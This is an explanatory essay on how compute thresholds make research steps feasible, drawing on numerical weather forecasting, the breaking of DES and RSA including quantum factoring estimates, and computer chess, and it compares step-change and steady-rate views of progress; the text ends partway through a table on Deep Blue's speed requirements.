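# When research steps become feasible: compute thresholds, the limits of researchers, and sudden or steady progress

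## Two ways computing power helps research: faster steps and newly possible steps

Computing power, or compute for short, is the number of arithmetic operations that a project has available or uses. Extra compute can speed up work that researchers already do. It can also make feasible a calculation or experiment that nobody could previously have finished in time for the result to matter. People who study technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), disagree about how much of it comes from these newly feasible steps and how much from every part of the work getting steadily faster. The disagreement matters for forecasting because a trend that has been smooth for ten years is a poor guide to the eleventh if an important result needs only slightly more compute than is now available.

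Weather forecasting is a convenient first example because someone wrote down the calculation, and guessed how much work it would take, almost thirty years before a machine could do it.

### Richardson's forecast and the ENIAC

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed to compute the weather from the laws of physics. He would divide the map into squares, take the measured state of the air above each, calculate how pressure and wind would change over a few hours, and repeat the calculation. He tried the method on real data while serving as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, Richardson (1922) wrote that it took him "the best part of six weeks" to draw up the calculation forms and work out new values for two columns of air.

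Richardson supposed that a practised computer (the word then meant a person) might work ten times faster than he had, and that 32 such people could finish two columns in three hours, the period of weather covered by one time step. From this, the meteorologist Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, calculates that Richardson's own work took 32 × 3 × 10 = 960 hours, which is forty days, or about six weeks, without sleep. Lynch thinks it more likely that Richardson worked about ten hours a week for some two years.

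Richardson estimated that keeping pace with the weather of the whole globe would take 64,000 human computers, with 32 people for each of 2,000 active columns on the map. He imagined them in a huge round theatre, where a man in a central pulpit would shine a rosy light on any region that ran ahead and a blue light on any that fell behind. This figure was also too low. On Lynch's count, the whole globe would have needed 204,800 people, and Richardson may have had in mind only the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. A useful forecast must also finish before the weather arrives. With a fivefold allowance for lead time, a global forecast by Richardson's method would have needed more than a million people, about 16 times his published figure.

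Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, reported four 24-hour forecasts computed on the ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer. Each took about 24 hours to compute, just fast enough to keep up with the weather. Much of that time went into sorting and feeding punched cards, about 100,000 over the four forecasts, and the team estimated that a more practised operation could cut the time to 12 hours per forecast. The arithmetic came to about a million multiplications and divisions. According to Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, the work went on for 33 days and nights, and von Neumann estimated that one person would have needed five years to do it by hand. In 1952 Charney's group ran the same prediction in five minutes on its own machine at Princeton. Lynch later ran the main loop on a laptop in about 30 milliseconds.

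A computer alone would not have corrected Richardson's trial forecast, which had the surface pressure changing by 145 hPa in six hours, roughly a hundred times too much. Lynch, in *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, reran the method by computer and got almost exactly the same number. When he adjusted the starting data to remove an imbalance, the change came out at less than 1 hPa.

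The error came from gravity waves, fast oscillations of the air that hardly affect tomorrow's weather but can dominate the rate of change at a given instant. Lynch's 2006 book on Richardson compares the mistake to judging the tide from the rise of a single wave. One remedy is to smooth the starting data, as Lynch did. Another is to take time steps short enough to follow every oscillation, which gives a noisy result that is about right on average but takes a great deal of compute. A third is to change the equations so that their solutions no longer include such waves.

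Charney and colleagues simplified the equations used for their forecast. The full set would have required time steps of 15 minutes or less, or nearly 100 rounds of calculation for a one-day forecast, which they considered a formidable number for the ENIAC. Their equation treats the atmosphere as a single layer and contains no gravity waves. They tried steps of one, two and three hours, and the forecasts were practically identical. With three-hour steps, a one-day forecast takes eight rounds. The forecast needed both the additional computing power of the ENIAC and the theory that reduced the amount of computation required.

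Computing power was necessary for numerical weather forecasting but far from sufficient. Lynch lists four obstacles in Richardson's day, one of which was the volume of calculation. Meteorologists also had to recover their balloons before they could read the instruments, which took days or weeks. Nobody understood why some numerical schemes became unstable, or how to keep imbalances in the data from spoiling the forecast. Between 1920 and 1950, balloons that reported by radio, better numerical analysis and a better theory of the atmosphere dealt with the other three problems.

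Useful forecasts also took time to develop. Charney and colleagues called the first of their four ENIAC forecasts "uniformly poor". Lynch later compared all four with a simple prediction of no change. On one common measure of error, the no-change prediction was better in three of the four cases, but the ENIAC forecasts were clearly better in three of the four on a measure of how well they placed the pressure gradients. Weather services had computer forecasts in operation within about five years, and the useful range has since grown by about a day per decade.

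### Multipliers and step changes

A *research step* is a piece of work that a project requires, such as a calculation, an experiment, a proof, or the training run that produces an AI model. Its *feasibility threshold* is the minimum compute (or sometimes skill) needed to complete it within the available budget and time. A *step change* is the jump in what people can do when they cross that threshold. A *multiplier* is the factor by which already possible work gets faster or cheaper.

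The same improvement in hardware can make a step faster for one researcher and newly possible for another. Going from 24 hours on the ENIAC to five minutes at Princeton made the work nearly 300 times faster for a scientist who wanted to study the weather of January 1949. For someone who wanted to know tomorrow's weather, it made a useful forecast possible, since a one-day forecast that takes a day to compute comes too late. In principle, a well-funded group could have done the ENIAC experiment by hand, since twenty people could do five years of calculation in three months if the work divided up neatly. (Charney and colleagues did not recommend their method for hand computation.) A threshold therefore always depends on a budget and a deadline, and anyone who claims that a step was impossible before a certain date should specify both.

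The usual unit for compute is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition, multiplication or similar operation on numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The unit counts operations, regardless of how fast they are performed. The ENIAC stored its numbers differently, so strictly it performed no FLOP, but its roughly 250,000 multiplications and divisions per forecast give an idea of the scale. Quantities of compute differ so widely that people compare them in *orders of magnitude*, each a factor of ten. The ENIAC's day was about three million times as long as the laptop's 30 milliseconds, a difference of about six and a half orders of magnitude.

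### When does a step become feasible?

Suppose that a step needs C operations, that the most anyone will spend on it buys B operations today, and that this budget grows by a factor g every year. After t years the budget is B × gᵗ. The step becomes feasible when that equals C, which gives

t = log(C/B) / log(g)

with logarithms to any base. For a present-day value of g, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, assumes that installed AI compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. That is an assumption of the model and not a measurement, but it will do for an example. If a step needs 1,000 times more compute than anyone can now devote to it, then t = log(1,000)/log(4), which is about 5 years. If compute only doubled every two years, the same gap would take 20.

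Because the rule depends on the logarithm of C, even a crude estimate of C can give a usable date, but only while compute grows quickly. If compute grows fourfold a year, misjudging the required compute by a factor of 100 shifts the date by log(100)/log(4), or about 3.3 years. If compute doubles every two years, the same mistake shifts it by about 13 years. Richardson's factor of 16 would shift the date by two years in the fast case and eight in the slow one.

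A given error in C moves the date by the same number of years however distant the step is, but an error in the growth rate, g, changes the whole wait in proportion. If the budget doubles every year instead of quadrupling, a thousandfold gap takes ten years to close instead of five, and a millionfold gap takes twenty instead of ten. The main worry therefore shifts from C to whether the growth will last as the step gets more distant.

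C also falls as methods improve. If it falls by a factor of h each year, the gap shrinks by a factor of g × h each year, and the denominator becomes log(g × h). With g = 4 and h = 3, the thousandfold gap closes in under three years. But ideas like Charney's do not bring the same improvement every year. A forecaster in 1940 who knew Richardson's scheme and could predict computing power perfectly would still have been wrong about the date, because he would have estimated the computation needed for the wrong equations.

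Often nobody knows C even to within a few orders of magnitude. An essay for the Global Priorities Project on problems of unknown difficulty suggests treating the difficulty as equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between plausible limits. If those limits are a million-fold apart and compute grows fourfold a year, the budget takes about ten years to grow from the lower limit to the upper, and each of those years has about a one in ten chance of being the one when it reaches C. The essay adds that when the job includes a large part of known size, say 1,000 units of repetitive work, the total cannot be less than 1,000 and is more likely to be near that figure.

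A group with a long calculation can sometimes finish sooner by waiting to buy a faster computer. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a form of Moore's law. If a group waits s months before buying its computer, a job that would take N months today finishes after s + N × 2^(−s/18) months. Waiting therefore saves time only when N is above 26. A ten-year calculation finishes soonest if the group waits about 40 months and then runs it for 26, for a total of five and a half years. If computing power grew fourfold a year, the cut-off would be about nine months. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same 26-month rule in a discussion of scientists racing to set computing records, but cautions that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will at some point fail.

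If a calculation would take too long to be worth starting, competent groups will hold off, so the field can look idle to outsiders shortly before it makes progress.

### How separate jumps add up to a smooth trend, or fail to

Progress can be steady even though each threshold is all-or-nothing. For example, a field might have twelve research steps of equal value and a compute budget that starts at 10²⁰ FLOP and grows fourfold a year, or tenfold about every 20 months.

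In one version of the field, the thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with three per order of magnitude. The researchers complete three steps every 20 months until none remain, so the total grows linearly over time.

In another version, one step needs 10²¹ FLOP, ten need between just over 10²² and 2 × 10²², and the last needs 10²⁴. The budget doubles in six months, so the field completes only one step in more than three years, then ten in the next six months.

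In the last version, the thresholds are again evenly spaced, but all the other steps depend on the result of the ninth, which needs 10²³ FLOP. That result might be an instrument or a proof technique. The compute for the eight easier steps becomes available on schedule, but none of them can be completed until the ninth succeeds. Those eight then follow at once, if compute was the only other thing they needed, and the field returns to its steady three steps per order of magnitude.

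| Budget (FLOP) | Years elapsed | Steps done, thresholds even | Steps done, thresholds clustered | Steps done, all waiting for the ninth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10²² | 3.3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 10²³ | 5.0 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| 10²⁴ | 6.6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Compute grows identically in all three cases, which also have the same start and finish. They differ in where the thresholds lie and whether one threshold delays the others. An observer with data only up to 3.3 years would forecast well in the even case and very badly in the other two.

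Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, works out the even case more generally. He assumes a field of many dissimilar problems whose difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, with no tendency for the harder ones to be worth more. About as many problems then have a difficulty of 10 to 100 as of 100 to 1,000, and returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the total resources spent brings roughly the same benefit. If resources grow exponentially, progress is linear over time. Cotton-Barratt notes that Nicholas Rescher reached the same law in 1978 by starting from the observation that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulate linearly while the resources behind them grow exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show a similar pattern.

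Cotton-Barratt identifies cases where the argument's assumptions fail. If one discovery is worth far more than the next biggest, returns around it will be sharply discontinuous, and the smooth law will not describe them. The law also fits badly at the beginning and end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of first-rate contributors, which grows logarithmically in mature fields but faster, as a square root, in young ones. The assumption that problems are independent is at least as questionable, because it rules out the last column of the table without argument.

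### The step-change view and the steady-rate view

Proponents of the *step-change view* think that clustered thresholds and steps that delay all the others are common, at least where the stakes are high. They argue mainly that one research step cannot substitute for another. Even if Richardson's forms had been filled in a hundred times faster, he would still have had no forecast if any necessary ingredient had been missing.

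Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a version of this argument about AI systems that do AI research. He separates capability, the share of research tasks an AI can perform, from efficiency, its research output per unit of compute on those tasks. The standard economic model of research does not distinguish the two, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his judgment seems right. However, the example supports the distinction between capability and efficiency more than it supports sudden jumps, since the share of tasks that AI can do rises smoothly in his own formal model.

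Sudden progress can come more directly from methods that show their value only with a large amount of compute. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, asks whether the most important advances in AI methods are of this kind. If so, researchers with small budgets could try the right idea and see no benefit.

On the *steady-rate view*, thresholds are numerous and well scattered, and large results are made of many small ones, so the effect of compute is best described as a rate. Rescher's straight lines are the classic evidence. For AI, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) plots OpenAI's research compute against the time horizon of its systems, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the systems complete half the time. From 2018 to 2025, both follow nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so the paper's model makes growth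 in the horizon proportional to growth in compute.

Multipliers suit this view, and much current work on AI uses them. *TasteVal* (2026) expresses each AI model's research judgement as a multiplier on compute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quadrupling the compute given to research doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Multipliers can have limits. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what happens if the supply of AI researchers grows without end while compute stays fixed. In one illustration, the speed of progress levels off at about 32 times today's. But compute and labour still set the speed of progress in this model, which does not include steps that nobody can yet do.

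Defenders of step changes can reply that trend lines average over hundreds of tasks, so a smooth average is compatible with a sudden change in the one task that mattered. Defenders of steady progress can reply that anyone can produce a jump by choosing a measure with a pass mark. For example, a weather model either runs faster than the weather happens or it doesn't, but forecasts have gradually gained a day of lead time per decade at the same accuracy.

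The two views also require different information for forecasting. The steady-rate view requires only a long enough record of past progress. Under the step-change view, a forecaster has to name the step, estimate C, B and g for it, and know what is missing besides computing power, which in Richardson's case was three of the four obstacles. Because step-change forecasts are easy to construct after the event, they are a fair test only where somebody published an estimate of C before the budget reached it.

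## Code-breaking: a field that publishes forecasts of what will become feasible

Cryptographers routinely publish estimates of how much work a calculation will take, years before anyone can carry it out. They need these estimates because an eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and attack it later with a better computer. A company that wants to keep a contract confidential for 20 years therefore needs a key that nobody will be able to break in that time. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) bases the choice of key size on how long the information needs protection, how large the margin of safety should be, and how quickly computers and methods of attack will improve.

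Code-breaking is also easier to forecast than most research. The attacker knows exactly which calculation to perform, and anyone can work out how much computing it requires from the method and the length of the key. The result is unambiguous too, because the two numbers the attacker finds either multiply to give the published number or they don't.

### How the work grows with the length of the key

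In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key. If the cipher has no weakness, an attacker has to try keys one by one. A key of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so finding the right one takes an average of about 2ᵇ⁻¹ trials. Each extra bit doubles the work. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has 56-bit keys, so trying keys takes an average of about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ trials.

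RSA, a cipher named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, works differently. The receiver publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message, but reading it requires the primes. An attacker could try every prime up to the square root of N, in which case a 112-bit N would be about as strong as a DES key. Much faster methods exist, so N has to be much longer. For the best of them, the number field sieve, the work grows roughly as

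L(N) = exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

For numbers near 512 bits, the work of factoring doubles with about every 18 extra bits. Going from 512 to 1,024 bits multiplies the work by about 7.5 million, whereas doubling a DES-sized key from 56 to 112 bits multiplies the work of breaking it by 7 × 10¹⁶. The factoring formula overstates the actual number of operations, so cryptographers use it only for ratios. They measure the work one factorization took and use the formula to scale up to larger numbers.

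Factoring a large number is an all-or-nothing research step, because the number field sieve yields no factors until it has finished. By contrast, someone who searches for the key to a symmetric cipher has an even chance of finding it after trying half the keys.

### The machine that broke DES

Before DES became official, the National Bureau of Standards, which had proposed it, held a workshop where experts considered whether trends in chip-making would allow a machine to recover DES keys. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design for such a machine, priced at $20 million. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described a much cheaper one in detail, using only mature technology to avoid guessing about the future. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built one.

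| Year | Machine | Price | Average time per key | Price × time (dollar-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's design | $20 million | 12 hours | 10 million |
| 1980 | Diffie's revised estimate | $50 million | 2 days | 100 million |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 150,000 |
| 1998 | EFF's machine | $130,000 | 112 hours | 600,000 |

The prices and times come from Lenstra and Verheul. The last column is price multiplied by time, so a lower figure means a more cost-effective machine. That figure rose tenfold between 1977 and 1980, although three years of cheaper chips should have cut it to a quarter. If Diffie's revision was right, the original estimate was too low by a factor of about 40, equivalent to eight years of progress if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.

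From 1980 onwards, that 18-month rule works well. Lenstra and Verheul reason that a $1 million version of the 1980 machine would have needed 100 days per key, and that by 1993 the same money should have bought a machine that needed six hours. Wiener's design needed three and a half hours. By 1998, $130,000 should have bought a machine with an average search time of 4.6 hours, about 24 times faster than the one EFF built. Paul Kocher, the EFF machine's principal designer, attributed the gap to the project's small scale and told Lenstra and Verheul that doubling the budget would have quadrupled the performance. Their comparison is weaker evidence than a forecast from 1980 would be, because they made it in hindsight, but they used a common version of Moore's law and did not fit a new rate to the DES machines.

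EFF spent less than a year and less than $250,000 on the project. In July 1998 its machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours, having tried about a quarter of the possible keys. The following January, EFF and volunteers with ordinary computers reached 240 billion keys a second and found another key in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

Nobody has published an attack on DES much faster than trying every key, so the required work stayed the same and the date of feasibility depended on the budget. Lenstra and Verheul remark that $50 million and two days were no great obstacle for certain organisations even in 1980. They also relate that, after Wiener presented his design at a conference, someone offered him a similar five-year-old machine at 85% of the price. Whether or not the story is true, the first public success may come long after the first secret one. Users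 were also slow to react. In a foreword to EFF's book about the machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in equipment for it.

### RSA-129 and the forty quadrillion years

In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit RSA number, later known as RSA-129, and RSA's inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read it. Ronald Rivest had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 Atkins, Graff and colleagues announced the answer in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, whose title is the decrypted message.

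Rivest assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a third, in a nanosecond. Atkins and colleagues thought such a machine would still stretch the imagination in 1994. He went wrong in the number of multiplications, 1.3 × 10³³. They suspected he had in mind a factoring method called Pollard's rho and miscounted a zero, though Rivest could not remember. On his imaginary machine, a newer method based on elliptic curves would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than he estimated, an improvement Atkins and colleagues attributed "solely to improved factoring methods".

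Much of this error was avoidable, because most of the gap between 40 quadrillion years and the eventual result came from overlooking methods that already existed or appeared within months. According to Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology*, the first method whose running time grows slowly enough to make large factorizations practical dates from 1975. The RSA inventors' 1978 paper used a formula for another such method, the linear sieve. At one operation per nanosecond, that formula gives about 11 years for 125 digits, not counting the last stage of the calculation.

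Atkins and colleagues used the quadratic sieve, a method from the early 1980s that finds two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides (x − y)(x + y), and about half the time x − y shares a prime factor with N. For example, 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 91, and 9 = 3². The difference 10 − 3 is 7, and 91 = 7 × 13. For a large N, such pairs are too rare to find directly, so the sieve collects millions of partial results called relations. A second stage then uses a huge matrix to determine which relations combine into a pair of squares.

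About 600 volunteers ran the sieve on more than 1,600 machines for just under 220 days and collected 8.4 million relations. A parallel supercomputer took 45 hours to process the matrix, which had over half a million rows and columns. The finish was hard to predict even with the work under way. In December 1993, the trend suggested that the team would need more than 13 million relations, but then the usable combinations began to accumulate faster than the fitted curve. On 2 April 1994, the fourth pair the team tried gave the factors.

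The whole job took 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS years, where a MIPS year is the work that a computer running at a million instructions per second does in a year. Scaling up from earlier results with the same method gives an estimate of about 4,200. A similar estimate for 120 digits, scaled up from a 116-digit factorization, was 950 MIPS years, and the actual figure was 825. As long as the method stayed the same, forecasters could predict to within about 50% how much computing the next record would take.

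Atkins and colleagues then estimated that factoring a 512-bit number, which has 155 digits, would need at least 500,000 MIPS years with the quadratic sieve. They warned that the new number field sieve might do better and advised against any firm prediction. Lenstra and Verheul report that in August 1999 a team used the number field sieve to factor a 512-bit number in under 10,000 MIPS years. MIPS years measure the amount of work, not the time it takes, so the fiftyfold saving came from the better algorithm rather than faster computers, and it put the step within reach of much smaller computing budgets.

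Factoring records rose without a sudden jump, and the factoring of RSA-129 looks abrupt only when compared with the estimate of 40 quadrillion years. According to Lehigh University's chronology, hard 27-digit numbers were out of reach in 1967, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories factored a 69-digit number in the early 1980s, and 100 digits followed around 1990. O'Reilly's *The RSA Challenge* dates the later records to June 1993 for 120 digits, April 1994 for 129, April 1996 for 130, February 1999 for 140, and August 1999 for 155.

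### Forecasting better algorithms as a trend

Lenstra and Verheul included better algorithms in their forecast. They judged that over the previous 25 years, improved factoring methods had helped about as much as faster computers. They therefore assumed by default that each would keep halving the cost of factoring every 18 months, so that together they would cut it to a quarter in that time. In the formula for when a step becomes feasible, this means setting both g and h to about 1.6 a year. They also assumed that attackers' budgets would double every ten years.

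They assumed as a baseline that DES was safe enough for business in 1982, when breaking a key took about half a million MIPS years. For each later year, they calculated how much work would be equally out of reach, and then how long a key must be to require that much work. Their table recommends RSA keys of 1,028 bits for 2002, 1,881 for 2020 and 2,493 for 2030. For symmetric ciphers, against which they expected no better attacks, 86 bits would be enough for 2020. They reported that the table hardly changed if they started from the factoring records of 1988 or 1994 instead of 1999, which suggests that algorithms had improved fairly steadily until 1999.

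After that, factoring progressed more slowly than Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions implied. If hardware and algorithms had improved at the rates they assumed, the machine time that factored a 512-bit number in 1999 would have been enough for 768 bits by early 2009. Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues factored a 768-bit number in December 2009, but the sieving alone took about 1,500 years of single-processor time, while the whole 1999 effort had taken at most 20 years on a PC. In February 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored an 829-bit number. At the assumed rates, the 1999 machine time would have been enough for that in 2011, and for about 1,150 bits by 2020.

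Rivest had allowed for too little algorithmic progress, and Lenstra and Verheul for too much. The 2020 team was still using the number field sieve, more than thirty years after John Pollard invented it. An average rate of improvement can hold for decades when new methods arrive often, as they did from the 1970s to the 1990s, but it can't be used to predict when they will stop arriving. Lenstra and Verheul's error was on the safe side, since they meant their key sizes to be cautious. Some official bodies have accepted shorter keys. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists 2,048 bits as the minimum up to 2030 in guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

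Lenstra and Verheul also warned that a single bright idea could make a cipher useless, as happened in the 1980s to a popular family of ciphers based on the knapsack problem. They left quantum computers out of the forecast because it was unclear whether anyone could build one.

### How large a quantum computer would break RSA?

In 1994 Peter Shor published a method for factoring on a quantum computer, whose basic units, qubits, can be in a mixture of 0 and 1. The number of operations grows only as a power of the length of the number being factored, so longer keys give little protection. But physical qubits make frequent errors, so designers have to combine hundreds or thousands of them into one reliable logical qubit. Forecasters therefore usually express the threshold for breaking RSA as a number of physical qubits.

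Fowler and colleagues estimated in 2012 that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a widely used size, would take about a billion qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced the estimate to 20 million, though Gidney and Ekerå described their figures as ballpark. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced it again, to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Gidney assumed the same hardware as in 2019: a square grid on which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and a round of error correction every microsecond.

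Part of the saving came from new arithmetic. Researchers had widely assumed that calculating with an n-bit number takes at least n logical qubits. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to use little more than half as many, by working with remainders after division by many small primes and keeping only an approximate result. Their method was slow because it needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive type of logical operation), compared with 3 billion in 2019. Gidney reduced the count to 6.5 billion. He also cut the number of physical qubits needed to store each idle logical qubit from 1,352 to 430.

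The twentyfold reduction since 2019 is mostly in the size of the machine, not in the total work. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is about 6.7 million qubit-days, and Gidney's 900,000 qubits for five days is about 4.5 million. Size matters more for predicting the date, since somebody has to build the machine and few attackers would mind waiting five days instead of eight hours. Slowing down the 2019 method would not have achieved the same reduction, because the six-day version that Gidney and Ekerå considered still needed 16 million qubits.

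Gidney saw no way to achieve another tenfold saving on the same hardware. The lower estimates of 2026 assume different hardware. Pinnacle, for example, a design by Webster and colleagues, would take 98,000 qubits and about a month. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that each qubit would need connections to ten others, and that nobody has an efficient way to decode the errors. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms, which tend to be much slower. One version of Pinnacle needs 1.1 million qubits and a year if each cycle takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond.

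*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates 22,593 qubits and just over three days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits with built-in protection against bit-flips, the errors that turn a 0 into a 1. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit-flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If bit-flips happen about once an hour, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits. Most of the team work for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits, so the lower figure is best read as a target for their hardware.

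Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that the number of qubits required, multiplied by the running time, has fallen by five orders of magnitude in fifteen years. But by their account, a quantum computer without error correction can perform only thousands of operations, while breaking a 2,048-bit key takes billions. It is uncertain how much further the requirement will fall, because the recent estimates depend so much on what hardware people decide to build.

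Governments cannot wait for that uncertainty to clear, because replacing ciphers takes years and some of today's secrets must be kept for decades. In a draft report, NIST proposes discouraging the use of vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbidding it after 2035. Gidney does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports those dates because he prefers security "to not be contingent on progress being slow."

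## Computer chess and Go: steady gains in strength and a sudden win over the champion

A chess program on a slow computer still plays chess, only less well, whereas a factoring program that stops halfway produces nothing. Researchers can therefore measure a chess program's strength year by year and compare it with the computing power the program uses. Programs for chess and for the Asian board game Go improved over decades, but most people remember two wins. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in March 2016, AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of all time.

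### Searching ahead, and measuring strength

A chess program builds a tree of possible continuations. Its own legal moves are the first branches, the opponent's replies branch from each of those, and so on. Each move by one player is a *ply*. At a chosen depth, the program scores every position by features such as the pieces left and king safety. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move, to find the first move that leads to the best result it can force.

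If every position offers 10 moves, a four-ply search has 10⁴ positions to score and a six-ply search has 10⁶. Real chess positions offer about 35 moves, but a program can skip many of them. For example, once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. With ideal move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by only about six, the square root of 35. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) also reports that searching one ply deeper takes, on average, six times the search speed. Go has far more positions to search than chess. After one move by each player, there are about 130,000 possible positions in Go and 400 in chess.

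Elo ratings measure the strength of players and programs. If one player is d points ahead of another, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Chess programs took about 49 years to cross that range.

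### What ten times more compute goes with

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on performance and computing power in five fields. For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times more compute | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
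|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error (°F) | −0.33 | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure (0 to 100) | +6.7 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in exploratory offshore wells | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The chess data run from 1957 to 2019 and the Go data start in 1990. The other fields were harder to document. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could determine the computing power used in only five. They had planned to study four oil companies but had usable data for only one. Because companies drill the easy wells first, they removed a downward trend in its success rate before the analysis. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, compute explains 73% to 92% of the variation.

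Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady improvement requires exponential growth in compute. In chess and Go, this is partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by about four, and strength measured in odds grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.6. Their conclusion holds as stated for temperature errors, which are measured in ordinary degrees.

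A correlation between compute and performance does not show that compute caused the improvement, because any two quantities that rise for decades will correlate. Software improved over the same period as hardware, so a regression on compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute. Thompson and colleagues accept that their percentages include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. They base their causal claim mainly on experiments by practitioners. The US weather agency, for example, tests whether a computer twice as fast would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Thompson and colleagues also argue that organisations would be unlikely to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines if the machines did not work.

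Thompson and colleagues also repeated the analysis using changes instead of levels, to see whether larger increases in compute went with larger gains. In Go the figure fell only slightly, to 209 points. In chess it fell to 93, and compute explained just 3% of the variation. Among the weather forecasts, only the three-day one still showed a statistically significant effect. They point out that this is a demanding test because programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware. The chess version also uses 82 data points, compared with 31 in the main analysis, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

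Running the same chess software at different speeds gives better causal evidence. Hsu and colleagues report that in the 1970s a program called Chess 4.5 played more than 200 points better on a computer ten times faster than its usual one. At Bell Laboratories, the builders of a chess machine called Belle found that each extra ply added about 200 points. If each ply takes six times the work, that is 257 points per tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues later found by correlation. Faster hardware therefore made chess programs stronger by about the amount the trend suggests, but its share of the total improvement is less certain.

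### The hardware forecast for Deep Blue

In October 1989 Kasparov easily won an exhibition match against Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. Hsu and colleagues used the match to estimate how fast a machine would have to be to equal him. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's, and they allowed another 200 because he had studied the machine's games. At 200 points per extra ply of search, closing the 550-point gap would take three more plies. Each ply requires six times the speed, so three require 6³ = 216 times. Deep Thought examined 700,000 positions per second, so the new machine would have to examine at least 150 million.

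Thompson and colleagues quote a simpler rule from the Deep Blue team's planning, that each tenfold increase in speed adds 200 Elo points. By that rule, gaining 550 points requires a speedup of 2.75 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 560. The table compares the results.

| Rule | Speed-up needed | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points per ply, rounded up to three plies | 216 | 150 million |
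| 200 points per tenfold speed-up | 560 | 390 million |
| 242 points per tenfold speed-up (the 2022 estimate) | 190 | 130 million |

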